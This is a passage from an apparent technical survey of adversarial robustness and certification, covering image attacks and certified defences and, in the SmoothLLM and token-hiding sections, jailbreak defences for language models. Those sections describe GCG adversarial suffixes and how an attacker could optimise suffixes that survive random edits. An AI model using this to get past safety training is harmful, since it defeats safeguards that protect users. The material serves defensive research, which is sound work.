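LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues' alternative, uses a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a change of ℓ2 length r can alter the distance by at most r. In the same test, LipSim agreed with people 86% of the time on unaltered images and 72% of the time on images altered by changes of size 2. The guarantee stops small changes from producing large distances, which is an improvement for someone who uses the distance to find copies of an image. It doesn't solve the attacker's version of the problem, because large, visible changes can still produce small distances.

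An evaluator can check the finished images with a second distance that the search didn't use. In the DASH table, Carlini and Wagner's images are closer to the originals by SSIM, while DASH's are closer by LPIPS. Neither ranking establishes which images look better to people, and a second learned distance may share the first one's weaknesses. The evaluator should therefore also show people a random sample of the images.

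### When thresholds don't match

Laidlaw and colleagues' LPIPS limit of 0.5 isn't on the same scale as the LPIPS scores in many other papers, because they leave out the weights learned from human judgements and take the square root of the total. Without the square root, their limit would be 0.25. LPIPS distances also depend on the network used to compute them. Distances computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, tend to be about twice those computed with ResNet-50.

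They tried to correct for this last difference by using a limit of 0.5 when AlexNet measured the distance and 0.25 when the attacked ResNet-50 did. With the halving method used to bring images back within the limit, LPA reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 4.2% under the AlexNet distance and 39.6% under the ResNet-50 distance. One likely reason for the gap is that limiting changes to the classifier's own activations also limits changes to its scores. Comparing models therefore requires measuring distance with one fixed network, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their main tests.

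Even limits calibrated with people may allow more visible changes for one attack than for another. People noticed 42% of the changes at ReColorAdv's medium limit, almost four times the share they noticed at the medium ℓ∞ limit. Researchers can compare two attacks at the same visibility, even if their limits have different units, by running each attack at several limits and plotting accuracy against the share of changes that people notice.

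### When the true label changes

None of the human studies above asked people to name the object. If someone can't tell an altered image from the original, its label almost certainly hasn't changed, but noticing a difference doesn't show whether it has.

For LPA, this uncertainty doesn't overturn the result. The attack succeeded on 98% of images at a limit where people noticed 27% of the changes. Even if every noticed change had altered the correct label, the model would still be wrong on roughly 71% of images. The same reasoning gives no useful bound for an attack whose changes people always notice, such as one that redraws the background.

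Changed labels also affect how to interpret accuracy under attack. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 attacked images right, and people give a new label to 30 of the 80 it gets wrong. The attack has then found valid adversarial examples for only 50 images, so the upper bound on robust accuracy is 50%, not 20%.

To detect this problem, an evaluator can run a labelling test like the one in the MNIST study, letting people choose any class and not showing them the originals. The evaluator can set aside the images on which people disagree and report how many there are.

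### Attack types left out of the test

Adding an attack to a list can lower a network's accuracy against the whole list but never raise it. In the ImageNet-100 results, the ℓ2-trained network's lowest accuracy against any one of the five attacks was 22.8%, but it classified only 12.3% of images correctly under all five. Different attacks caused errors on different images, and an attack outside the list may cause more.

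Training on the whole list doesn't solve this. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on whichever of four attacks was worst for each image. The network had 21.4% accuracy against those four attacks together, but only 1.1% under LPA, which they hadn't used in training.

An evaluator can test for this gap by holding some attack types out of training, but these need to differ in kind from the training attack. The ℓ2-trained network had an accuracy of 41.0% under the ℓ2 attack, 56.6% under the JPEG attack and 22.8% under stAdv. Holding out only the JPEG attack would therefore overstate how well the network's robustness carries over to other attacks.

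Developers also have to avoid using the held-out attacks to make design choices. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their perceptual models on the five attacks, but they did use accuracy against those attacks on CIFAR-10 to compare several versions of the training method. An attack type chosen after the design was final would be a stricter test.

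## Certificates for rotations, patches and text edits

When a flexible attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A proof can rule this out, even for changes that fall outside any small norm ball, as long as it starts from an exact definition of the allowed changes, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Such a set can extend much further than a norm ball and still be easier to cover. Adding 0.4 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it an ℓ2 distance of 22, about 50 times the ℓ2 radius of 108/255. Brightness shifts are still easier to cover because they all lie on one straight line through the image, while a norm ball extends in 3,072 dimensions.

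### Smoothing over brightness and blur

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies randomized smoothing to the settings of a transformation instead of to the pixels. For brightness, the program picks one random shift for each copy of the image and adds it to every pixel. If the shifts are Gaussian with standard deviation τ and the winning class has probability at least p, the majority vote stays the same for every brightness shift smaller than τΦ⁻¹(p). With τ = 0.3 and p = 0.95, this covers shifts up to 0.49.

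The formula is the same as for pixel noise because brightness shifts add up. A shift of 0.2 followed by one of 0.1 equals a shift of 0.3, so an attacker's shift only moves the centre of the random ones. (The formal definition has no clipping at 0 or 1, so a brightened image saved in an ordinary file may lie outside the certified set.)

Gaussian blurs add up too, if their strength is measured by the squared radius of the blur. Since a blur can't be negative, TSS can draw its strength from an exponential distribution, which gives

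certified squared radius = average random strength × ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

With an average of 10 and p = 0.99, the result is 39, compared with 23 for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. On ImageNet, TSS certified 51.6% of images against every blur up to a squared radius of 36. Accuracy under attack was 52.6%, so the certificate understated robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

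### Rotation and the interpolation error

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice doesn't produce quite the same image as rotating it by 30 degrees once, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Random angles therefore don't give a valid certificate in the way that random brightness shifts do. TSS handles rotation and scaling with ordinary pixel noise instead:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles across the range.
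2. Run the usual smoothing procedure on each rotated image. All of them must get the same class, and R is the smallest of their ℓ2 radii.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest one in the sample. This distance is the interpolation error.
4. Certify the prediction if M is smaller than R.

Small norm balls around the sampled images then cover the whole range of angles. To compute M, the program samples a second, finer set of angles, measures the distance at each, and adds an allowance for how fast the distance can change between them. In one CIFAR-10 setting, it used 556 coarse angles with 200 finer ones in each gap, and computing the bound took less than two seconds. Only the coarse angles need votes from the model, whereas a single-level sample with the same precision would need votes at about 110,000 angles.

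Rotation also leaves the corners of the image undefined, so TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This removes about 21% of a square image, and the certificate applies only to a system that blackens the same area.

Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset, with 99.9% confidence for each certificate:

| Change | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Undefended network, attacked |
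|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to ±30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For large rotations on CIFAR-10, TSS is far better than no defence. On ImageNet, the undefended network does as well as TSS under rotation and 13 points better under scaling. It has no certificate, but an attacker who can vary only one setting can try a dense grid of values, so its score of 49.8% is probably close to its true robustness. TSS therefore provides a certificate on ImageNet but makes the network less robust to scaling.

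### Linear bounds on each pixel

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided random voting altogether. Their system, DeepG, encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on the angle, and passes these lines to a verifier of the kind that CROWN represents. It finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at several angles and fit the line that lies as close as possible below these values.
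2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change.
3. Check the gap in the middle of many small intervals, subtract the most it could shrink before the edge of each interval, and lower the line if the result is negative.

If an image of a black pixel on a white background is shifted sideways by t pixels, with t between −0.4 and 0.4, blending gives the black pixel's original position a value of |t|. Samples at t = −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 give values of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the best linear lower bound for them is a constant 0.2. That bound is too high near t = 0, where the true value is 0. The gap, which is the pixel value minus the bound, changes by at most 1 per pixel of shift. With the range split into four intervals of width 0.2, the smallest gap at a midpoint is −0.1, and it could fall by another 0.1 before the edge of the interval. DeepG therefore lowers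 the bound by 0.2, which makes it valid for every shift in the range.

Straight lines fit a narrow range better than a wide one, so it helps to split the range and verify each piece. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, built Super-DeepG, a version of DeepG that runs on a graphics processor. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, it certified 86 of 100 images with pieces of 6 degrees. With pieces of 1 degree, it certified 98, which were all the images that the network classified correctly. With the smaller pieces, DeepG took 211 seconds per image on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65 of 100 images, but DeepG took 40 minutes per image and Super-DeepG took 8 seconds.

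Training matters here as much as it does for norm balls. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced certified training for geometric changes, using a very fast interval-based verifier. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, the interval verifier certified 63.2% of 10,000 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1%. On the network without this training, the interval verifier never certified more than 23%, however finely Cohen and colleagues split the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

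The CIFAR-10 figures don't show whether TSS or Super-DeepG is better, because they come from different networks and 100 images leave a margin of error of about nine points. The methods also give different guarantees. TSS uses smoothing, so its certificates hold only with high probability, while Super-DeepG's hold with certainty. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, rule out smoothing because they need certainty to verify networks that detect runways during landing. But Super-DeepG has only been scaled to Tiny ImageNet, where it certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees on a network without geometric training.

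### Masking a patch

An attacker with a sticker can put any pixel values into a small region of the image. A certificate has to cover every position of that region and everything it could contain. PatchCleanser, a 2021 defence by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal, does this with a fixed set of masks, placed so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is.

If the model predicts the same label under every mask, the patch can't have produced that label, because at least one mask covers the whole patch. When the predictions differ, the defence has to determine which one is reliable.

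Suppose an image is a strip of eight pixels, all with the value 0.6, and the model calls it "light" if the visible pixels average more than 0.5. A patch can cover two neighbouring pixels, and the attacker sets the last two to 0. Four masks of three pixels each are enough to hide any such patch:

| Pixels hidden | Average of the others | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | Dark |
| 1 to 3 | 0.36 | Dark |
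| 3 to 5 | 0.36 | Dark |
| 5 to 7 | 0.48 | Dark |
| 6 to 8 | 0.60 | Light |

A majority vote would give the wrong answer. PatchCleanser instead takes the mask with the minority label and adds each of the other masks to it in turn. With pixels 6 to 8 hidden, the label stays "light" whichever mask PatchCleanser adds, so it returns "light". A wrong minority label would fail this test, because one of the added masks would hide the patch and restore the correct label.

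The argument works if the model classifies the original image correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks. The example takes ten runs, which all give "light", so the certificate covers every possible two-pixel patch. A photograph with 36 masks would need 666 runs. An evaluator can run this check on test images, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch, and then it doesn't have the original to check.

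### What LipSim certifies

LipSim, the perceptual distance with a Lipschitz constant of 1, also comes with a certificate. It concerns a comparison: given a reference picture x and two candidates x₀ and x₁, which candidate is closer to the reference? LipSim turns each picture into a list of numbers f(x) of length 1 and uses 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. If x₁ is closer, its lead over x₀ is

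lead = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = f(x) · (f(x₁) − f(x₀)).

Changing the reference by an ℓ2 distance r moves f(x) by at most r, so the lead shrinks by at most r times the distance between f(x₀) and f(x₁). The verdict is therefore certain to stay the same up to

radius = lead / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

If the distances are 0.5 and 0.4 and the candidates' lists are 0.4 apart, the radius is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.25. The general formula for Lipschitz networks would give only 0.05.

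Ghazanfari and colleagues report results for two versions that differ in how large a lead the training demanded:

| Lead demanded in training | Agrees with people, unaltered | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

LipSim still agreed with people on 82.9% of comparisons under an attack of size 0.5, slightly more than 108/255. This result appears to come from the version with 11.2% certified, since the accuracy on unaltered images matches. The certified and attacked figures differ by more than 70 points, and the true figure lies at an unknown point between them.

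The proof shows that LipSim's output doesn't change within an ℓ2 ball around the reference image, but not that the output matches human judgments of similarity. It also doesn't protect a classifier against every image to which LipSim assigns a small distance from the original. That would require verifying the classifier on all such images, some of which may be far from the original in pixel distance.

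### Counting edits in text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, but token 500 is no more similar to token 501 than to token 90,000. An ℓp distance between these numbers therefore doesn't measure how similar two texts are. Researchers count edits instead. The simplest count is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ.

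Even a few edits to a prompt produce too many versions to test. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 10³³ versions with exactly five tokens replaced.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, just as pixel norms are a poor measure of how much an image's appearance has changed. Replacing one word turns "How do I kill a process?" into a question about killing a person, and a model should not treat the two alike. A paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A certificate over edits is therefore most useful for requests that the model should refuse, because replacing a few words rarely makes them harmless.

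### SmoothLLM and its assumption

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. An attack called GCG does this by adding a suffix, a string of odd-looking characters that it finds with the model's gradients. Alexander Robey and colleagues noticed that such strings often stop working after a few random changes, and in 2023 they built a defence on this, SmoothLLM:

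1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly replace a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and have a judge program decide which responses are jailbreaks.
3. Return a response that agrees with the majority.

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once k or more of its characters change. A randomly altered copy of the prompt is then safe with at least the probability that k or more changes land in the suffix. For a prompt of 240 characters that includes a suffix of 100, changing 10% of the characters alters 24, about ten of them in the suffix. If k is 6, each copy is safe with a probability of at least 97.8%, and a majority vote over ten copies almost never fails.

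Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks became less successful with every changed character, but their success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The curve levels off at 1.3%, so by this fit no value of k satisfies SmoothLLM's assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace it with a weaker one, that after k or more changes the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. A copy is then safe with probability at least 0.95 × 97.8% = 92.9%. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of a successful defence, but by their formula two copies already give 99.5%, since a tie counts as safe. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey,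 2024) also tests a two-copy version, which needs only one extra query.

The 99.5% figure assumes that ε applies to each attack string separately, but the fitted curve describes an average over many strings. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string works on 5% of the copies, in which case voting nearly eliminates the risk. It could also mean that one string in twenty works on every copy. Voting doesn't help against such a string, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

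A rotation certificate guarantees the same prediction at every angle in the range, so an attacker cannot defeat it by choosing the angle. Both versions of the SmoothLLM certificate establish only that the defence works if the attack string is fragile. An attacker can search for one that is not fragile, for example by optimising it over many randomly edited copies, as attackers do against randomised image defences. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the random copies within a single call, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks built on a substitute are possible in theory. They also found that PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language, tolerates more changes than GCG does. In 2025, adaptive testing defeated many language-model defences that had passed tests with fixed attacks.

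### Hiding tokens at random

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim to prove safety for every prompt within a given number of edits, without assuming anything about the attack. Their program shows the model only a random subset of the tokens in the user's message. It repeats this up to 100,000 times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The system prompt and the chat template always stay visible, and the attacker is not allowed to edit them.

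A copy that hides all the edited tokens is the same for the original prompt and the edited one. If the message has n tokens, the program keeps m of them, and the attacker edits r, this happens with probability

ρ = C(n − r, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m tokens out of n. For n = 100, m = 10 and r = 5, ρ is 58%, so the edits can affect at most 42% of the votes. If 95% of the votes were for refusing, at least 53% still are, and the refusal is certified.

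Cheng and colleagues report much better results than this example suggests. With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the average certified radius was 14.6 tokens, compared with 4.2 for SmoothLLM. They also report certifying 73.5% of harmful prompts against five edits, compared with 9.2% for SmoothLLM.

Those radii can't be right. If the program keeps 70% of the tokens, a single edited token appears in 70% of the copies. A model that complies whenever it receives that token would comply in most copies, and the vote would flip. The error is in the theorem, which requires the winning answer to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, while the bound derived in its proof is 2 − 2ρ. For one edit with 70% of the tokens kept, the required lead is 0.4 under the theorem and 1.4 under the proof, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1.

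The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii that their proof allows, even if all the votes agree. It also lists the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
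| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

A valid certificate of this kind requires hiding more than half of the message, and extending it to more than three edits cuts the model's accuracy on MMLU by about half. The drop in GCG's success rate doesn't depend on the theorem, but it was shown only for particular attacks.

The certificate would also cover fewer kinds of edit than the paper allows its attacker to make. The attacker can insert and delete text, but the distance in the proof counts only positions at which two prompts of the same length differ. Inserting a word at the start shifts all the later tokens, so almost every position differs. GCG's suffix makes the prompt longer, so even a corrected certificate wouldn't cover the attack that the paper uses as its main test.

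### Gaps and combined changes

Each of these certificates has changes just outside it that an attacker could easily make:

| Certificate | Example of a change it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Rotation (TSS or DeepG) | The same rotation followed by JPEG compression |
| Patch (PatchCleanser) | Two smaller patches, far apart |
| Perceptual comparison (LipSim) | A small change to one of the candidates instead of the reference |
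| Jailbreak suffix (SmoothLLM) | A suffix that still works after random edits |
| Replaced tokens (random hiding) | One inserted token |

An attacker can also combine changes that are harmless separately. At the input (2, 1), the two-unit network keeps a positive margin if either the contrast rises by a factor of up to 2.5 or each pixel changes by up to 0.6. Raising the contrast by a factor of 2.5 gives (2.75, 0.25), and then lowering the second pixel by only 0.3 brings the margin to −0.1, which flips the prediction even though both separate certificates are correct.

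TSS can certify some combinations directly. These are its results on CIFAR-10 as the attacker gets more options:

| Allowed changes | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Undefended network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to ±30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Also brightness up to ±20% | 61.4% | 68.2% | 9.0% |
| Also any ℓ2 change up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 64.0% | 0.4% |

The ℓ2 allowance is about a third of 36/255, but it lowers certified accuracy by six points and leaves the undefended network with almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, TSS certified at least half of the images against blur, against translation, and against brightness and contrast together. When all four changes were allowed at once, it certified 32.8%, even though each range was much smaller.

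Combinations also take more computation, because each added type of change multiplies the number of cases. Super-DeepG splits a translation of up to one pixel in each direction into 100 squares. Adding rotation and scaling, with ten pieces each, would make 10,000 pieces. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) does examine all three together on large ImageNet networks.

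Li and colleagues added the ℓ2 allowance to cover attackers who don't perform the rotation exactly. Saving a CIFAR-10 image in an ordinary file rounds each value to the nearest 1/255, which typically changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.06. A rotated image that has been saved this way is therefore usually outside the certified set.

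## Judging and combining the results

A robustness report usually combines ordinary accuracy, proofs and attacks, and readers have to work out what they can conclude from the figures together. This example report is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

A model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images. A sound verifier proves that 620 of those predictions are robust within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. A gradient attack confined to the same ball changes another 210.

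| Outcome (invented) | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 100 |
| Broken by the attack | 210 |
| Neither proved nor broken | 70 |
| Proved | 620 |

Certified accuracy is 62%. The attack leaves 690 images correctly classified, so empirical robust accuracy is 69%. True robust accuracy on these images is between these figures, depending on how many of the 70 undecided images are robust.

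For new images from the same source, the evaluator also has to allow for sampling error. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for certified accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.030,

or 3 points, and the margin for 69% is almost the same. Robust accuracy on new images therefore lies between about 59% and 72%. Testing four times as many images would halve the sampling error but leave about 7% of images undecided. A tighter verifier or a stronger attack would reduce the undecided share but not the sampling error.

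*RRISE* (2026) puts the computation needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by randomized smoothing at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 30 GPU-hours per 1,000 images. Certifying all 50,000 images instead of 1,000 takes fifty times the computation but makes the estimate only seven times as precise.

The 3-point margin is the wrong test for comparing two models on the same images, because the margin of error on the difference depends on how many images have a proof for only one of the models. Suppose a second model has proofs for 640 images, 20 more than the first. If it gained proofs for 30 images and lost them for 10, the margin on the difference is about 12 images, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead. If it gained 150 and lost 130, the margin is about 33, and the lead could easily be chance. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report includes results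 for each image.

### A flexible attack on the same model

The evaluator then runs a flexible attack, which may warp and recolour each image within a perceptual limit. It breaks 560 of the 900 correctly classified images, including 300 of the 620 with proofs. Accuracy under this attack is 34%, below the certified accuracy of 62%.

Both results can be true because the certificates cover only changes of up to 2/255 per value. If the certificates are valid, each of the 300 altered images has at least one value that changed by more than that. The evaluator can check this by subtracting the original images from the altered ones.

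The counts also imply that between 320 and 340 images survive both attacks. The flexible attack left 320 proved images and 20 unproved images correctly classified. The gradient attack stays inside the ball, so it cannot break the proved images, but it may have broken any of the unproved ones.

If one of the 300 altered images differs from its original by no more than 2/255 in any value, the certificate for that original is false. Removing it would lower certified accuracy by only 0.1 points, but the same program produced the other 619 proofs, which may share the fault. The evaluator should first check that the verifier and the attack used the same weights, image scaling and arithmetic. If they did, the 62% certified accuracy is unsupported until someone finds the error and reruns the verifier.

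A single successful attack inside the certified ball is conclusive evidence of an error only if the certificate claims certainty. If each smoothing certificate may fail with probability 0.001, a test on 1,000 images can produce one false certificate by chance. Several false certificates would suggest an error in the program.

### A certificate for a wrong answer

During a test, the evaluator knows the original image and its label. A deployed system receives only the submitted image, which an attacker may already have altered. The system can compute a certificate around that image, but the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

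The two-unit network from the earlier sections has a margin of 2 at the input (2, 1) and a certified ℓ2 radius of 1. An attacker who lowers the second value by 2 submits (2, −1). The margin there is −2, so the prediction is wrong, but the certified radius is still 1. Because the two radii are equal, the system cannot use them to decide which input to trust more.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack to produce such certificates for images. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ that maximises

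L(x + δ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ).

L rewards a strong certificate for a wrong class, and the other terms are penalties that keep the change hard to notice:

- C grows with the average change in each colour channel.
- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, which favours smooth changes over speckled ones.
- D grows when the red, green and blue changes differ, so the attack tends to lighten or darken pixels instead of changing their colour.

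The attack has no fixed norm limit, so it can leave the certified ball.

To get a large certified radius from randomized smoothing, the attack must make the model give nearly all noisy copies of an image the same wrong label, so it averages its loss over 400 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, it tried every wrong class and kept the best result, but on ImageNet it tried only ten target classes to save computation.

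Whenever the smoothed classifier did not abstain on the original image, the attack found an altered image that it misclassified. A more restricted version, which made the same change to all three colour channels, succeeded 98.5% of the time. These are the average certified ℓ2 radii:

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
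| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions had larger radii than the predictions on natural images at every noise level, so a system that treated a large radius as a sign of an unaltered image would have trusted the attacked images more. Ghiasi and colleagues claim that attacked images have larger average radii in general, but on ImageNet their average radii were smaller at the two higher noise levels. The attack may have been weaker there because it tried only ten target classes.

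The certificates are still correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an original image has a certificate of radius r for the right class, and the altered image has one of radius s for a wrong class. The two balls can't overlap, because an input in both would need two different predictions, so the images must be at least r + s apart. With the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, that minimum distance is 1.12, which an attacker can cover by changing every pixel value by about 5/255. A smooth change of that size can be hard to see, but Ghiasi and colleagues support their claim that the changes are imperceptible with example images and report no test on people.

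They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method based on interval bounds. The eight larger networks trained at 8/255 correctly labeled and certified an average of 28.8% of unaltered images. After the attack, they gave 32.7% of images a wrong label and a certificate. They may have mislabeled some of these images before the attack, since networks certified at this radius often misclassify about half of unaltered images. At 2/255, about 15% of attacked images received a wrong label and a certificate according to the paper's text, but the table implies about half.

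### Whether certificates provide security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, though researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already made the prediction wrong, the nearest input with a different prediction may be one the model classifies correctly.

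They illustrate this with a smoothed classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, this classifier certifies every input at a radius of 0.34, even though it has learned nothing. They worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will see no need for other protection.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, based on an attack from an earlier paper. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the certified radius in two ways:

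1. While the prediction is still correct, every input within the radius is useless to the attacker, so the next step goes beyond it.
2. Once the prediction is wrong, every input within the new radius is wrong too, so the attacker can safely move that far back towards the original.

In the two-unit network, the attacker knows that a change shorter than 1 can't change the prediction at (2, 1). Lowering the second value by 1.5 gives (2, −0.5), where the prediction is wrong and the radius is 0.5. The attacker can then move back by almost 0.5 and stop just below (2, 0), the nearest point on the decision boundary.

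At σ = 0.5, the attack compares with PGD as follows:

| Dataset | Success, certificate-aware | Success, PGD | Median ℓ2 change, certificate-aware | Median ℓ2 change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates are almost equal, using the certificates reduces the median perturbation by 7% to 10%. The improvement on ImageNet is much larger but probably overstated. The medians include only successful attacks, and the certificate-aware attack succeeded on fewer images, which were probably easier to attack. The certificates also saved time. On CIFAR-10, the certificate-aware attack took about half a second per image, while PGD took over two seconds.

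Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows σ and the class probabilities can calculate the certified radius. They did not test how well this defense works. It can't stop an attacker who has the model, as their attacker did, because that attacker can compute the certificates directly. They state that their attack doesn't break any certificate. On CIFAR-10, the changes it found were typically 56% larger than the certified radius.

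### The case for certificates

The case for certificates assumes that the attacker's change to an image is no larger than the certified radius r, measured in the same norm. The altered image then lies inside the certified ball, so if the model classifies the original correctly, it also classifies the altered image correctly, whichever attack produced it.

This argument also works when the system doesn't know the original input. Mangal and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "certified defence": training a model to minimise its worst-case loss, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, and checking each input while the system is in use, with the model abstaining whenever the check fails.

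Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most r, and the system accepts a prediction only if its certified radius is at least r. The original image is within r of the submitted one, so it lies inside the certified ball and gets the same prediction. An accepted prediction is therefore wrong only if the model also misclassifies the original. In the invented report, an attacker limited to 2/255 could get wrong predictions accepted on at most the 100 images that the model already misclassified.

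The attacker can still cause abstentions, because moving an input by a distance t can lower a Lipschitz certificate's radius by up to t. The same is true of smoothing if the vote probabilities are exact, since the winning class's lowest possible probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), according to Zargarbashi and colleagues. To rule out abstentions under attack as well, the original input needs a certified radius of 2r.

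The two-unit network shows how the check works if the system expects changes of up to 0.4 and all the inputs in the table have the same true label:

| Submitted input | Distance from (2, 1) | Certified radius | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | Accepts, correct |
| (2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 | Accepts, correct |
| (2, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Abstains |
| (2, −0.3) | 1.3 | 0.3 | Abstains |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | Accepts, wrong |

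The check protects against every change of up to 0.4 and against some larger ones, but it fails when the attacker moves far enough past the decision boundary.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but make different assumptions. The defence of certificates depends on the attacker staying within r and the model being right about the original input. Ghiasi and colleagues assume that the attacker may exceed r as long as the image looks natural. Cullen and colleagues also assume that users will take a certificate as evidence that nobody has altered the input, though they accept that the prediction can't change if the attacker stays within the certified norm and radius.

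A certificate can't enforce the limit on the size of an attacker's change, and Shadow Attack shows that an attacker who controls the whole file can exceed it. The critics are therefore right that a certificate doesn't show whether an input is authentic. Their claim that certificates may make a system less secure has weaker support. Attackers who knew the certified radius succeeded with slightly smaller changes, but none of those changes fell inside the radius.

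### Probabilistic robustness

Some systems face random noise rather than an attacker. For a camera with a noisy sensor, the useful measure may be how often a random change causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a correct prediction stays correct after a change drawn from a stated distribution over a stated set.

If a certificate covers every possible change, an image with a correct prediction has a probabilistic robustness of 100%. The reverse doesn't hold, because adversarial examples may be too rare for random sampling to find. If 3,000 random changes cause no error, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about one change in 1,000 does, but an attacker needs to find only one such change.

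In images, random changes can do far less harm than worst-case changes. For example, suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights of equal size w. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the worst direction lowers the margin by 3,072wε. Suppose the margin is half of that, 1,536wε, so the attack succeeds at half the radius. If each value instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the margin changes with a standard deviation of only 32wε. An error would require a change 48 standard deviations from the average, so probabilistic robustness is practically 100% even though an attack is easy.

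Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both kinds of robustness in 229 models. These results are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per value:

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Probabilistic robustness, 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
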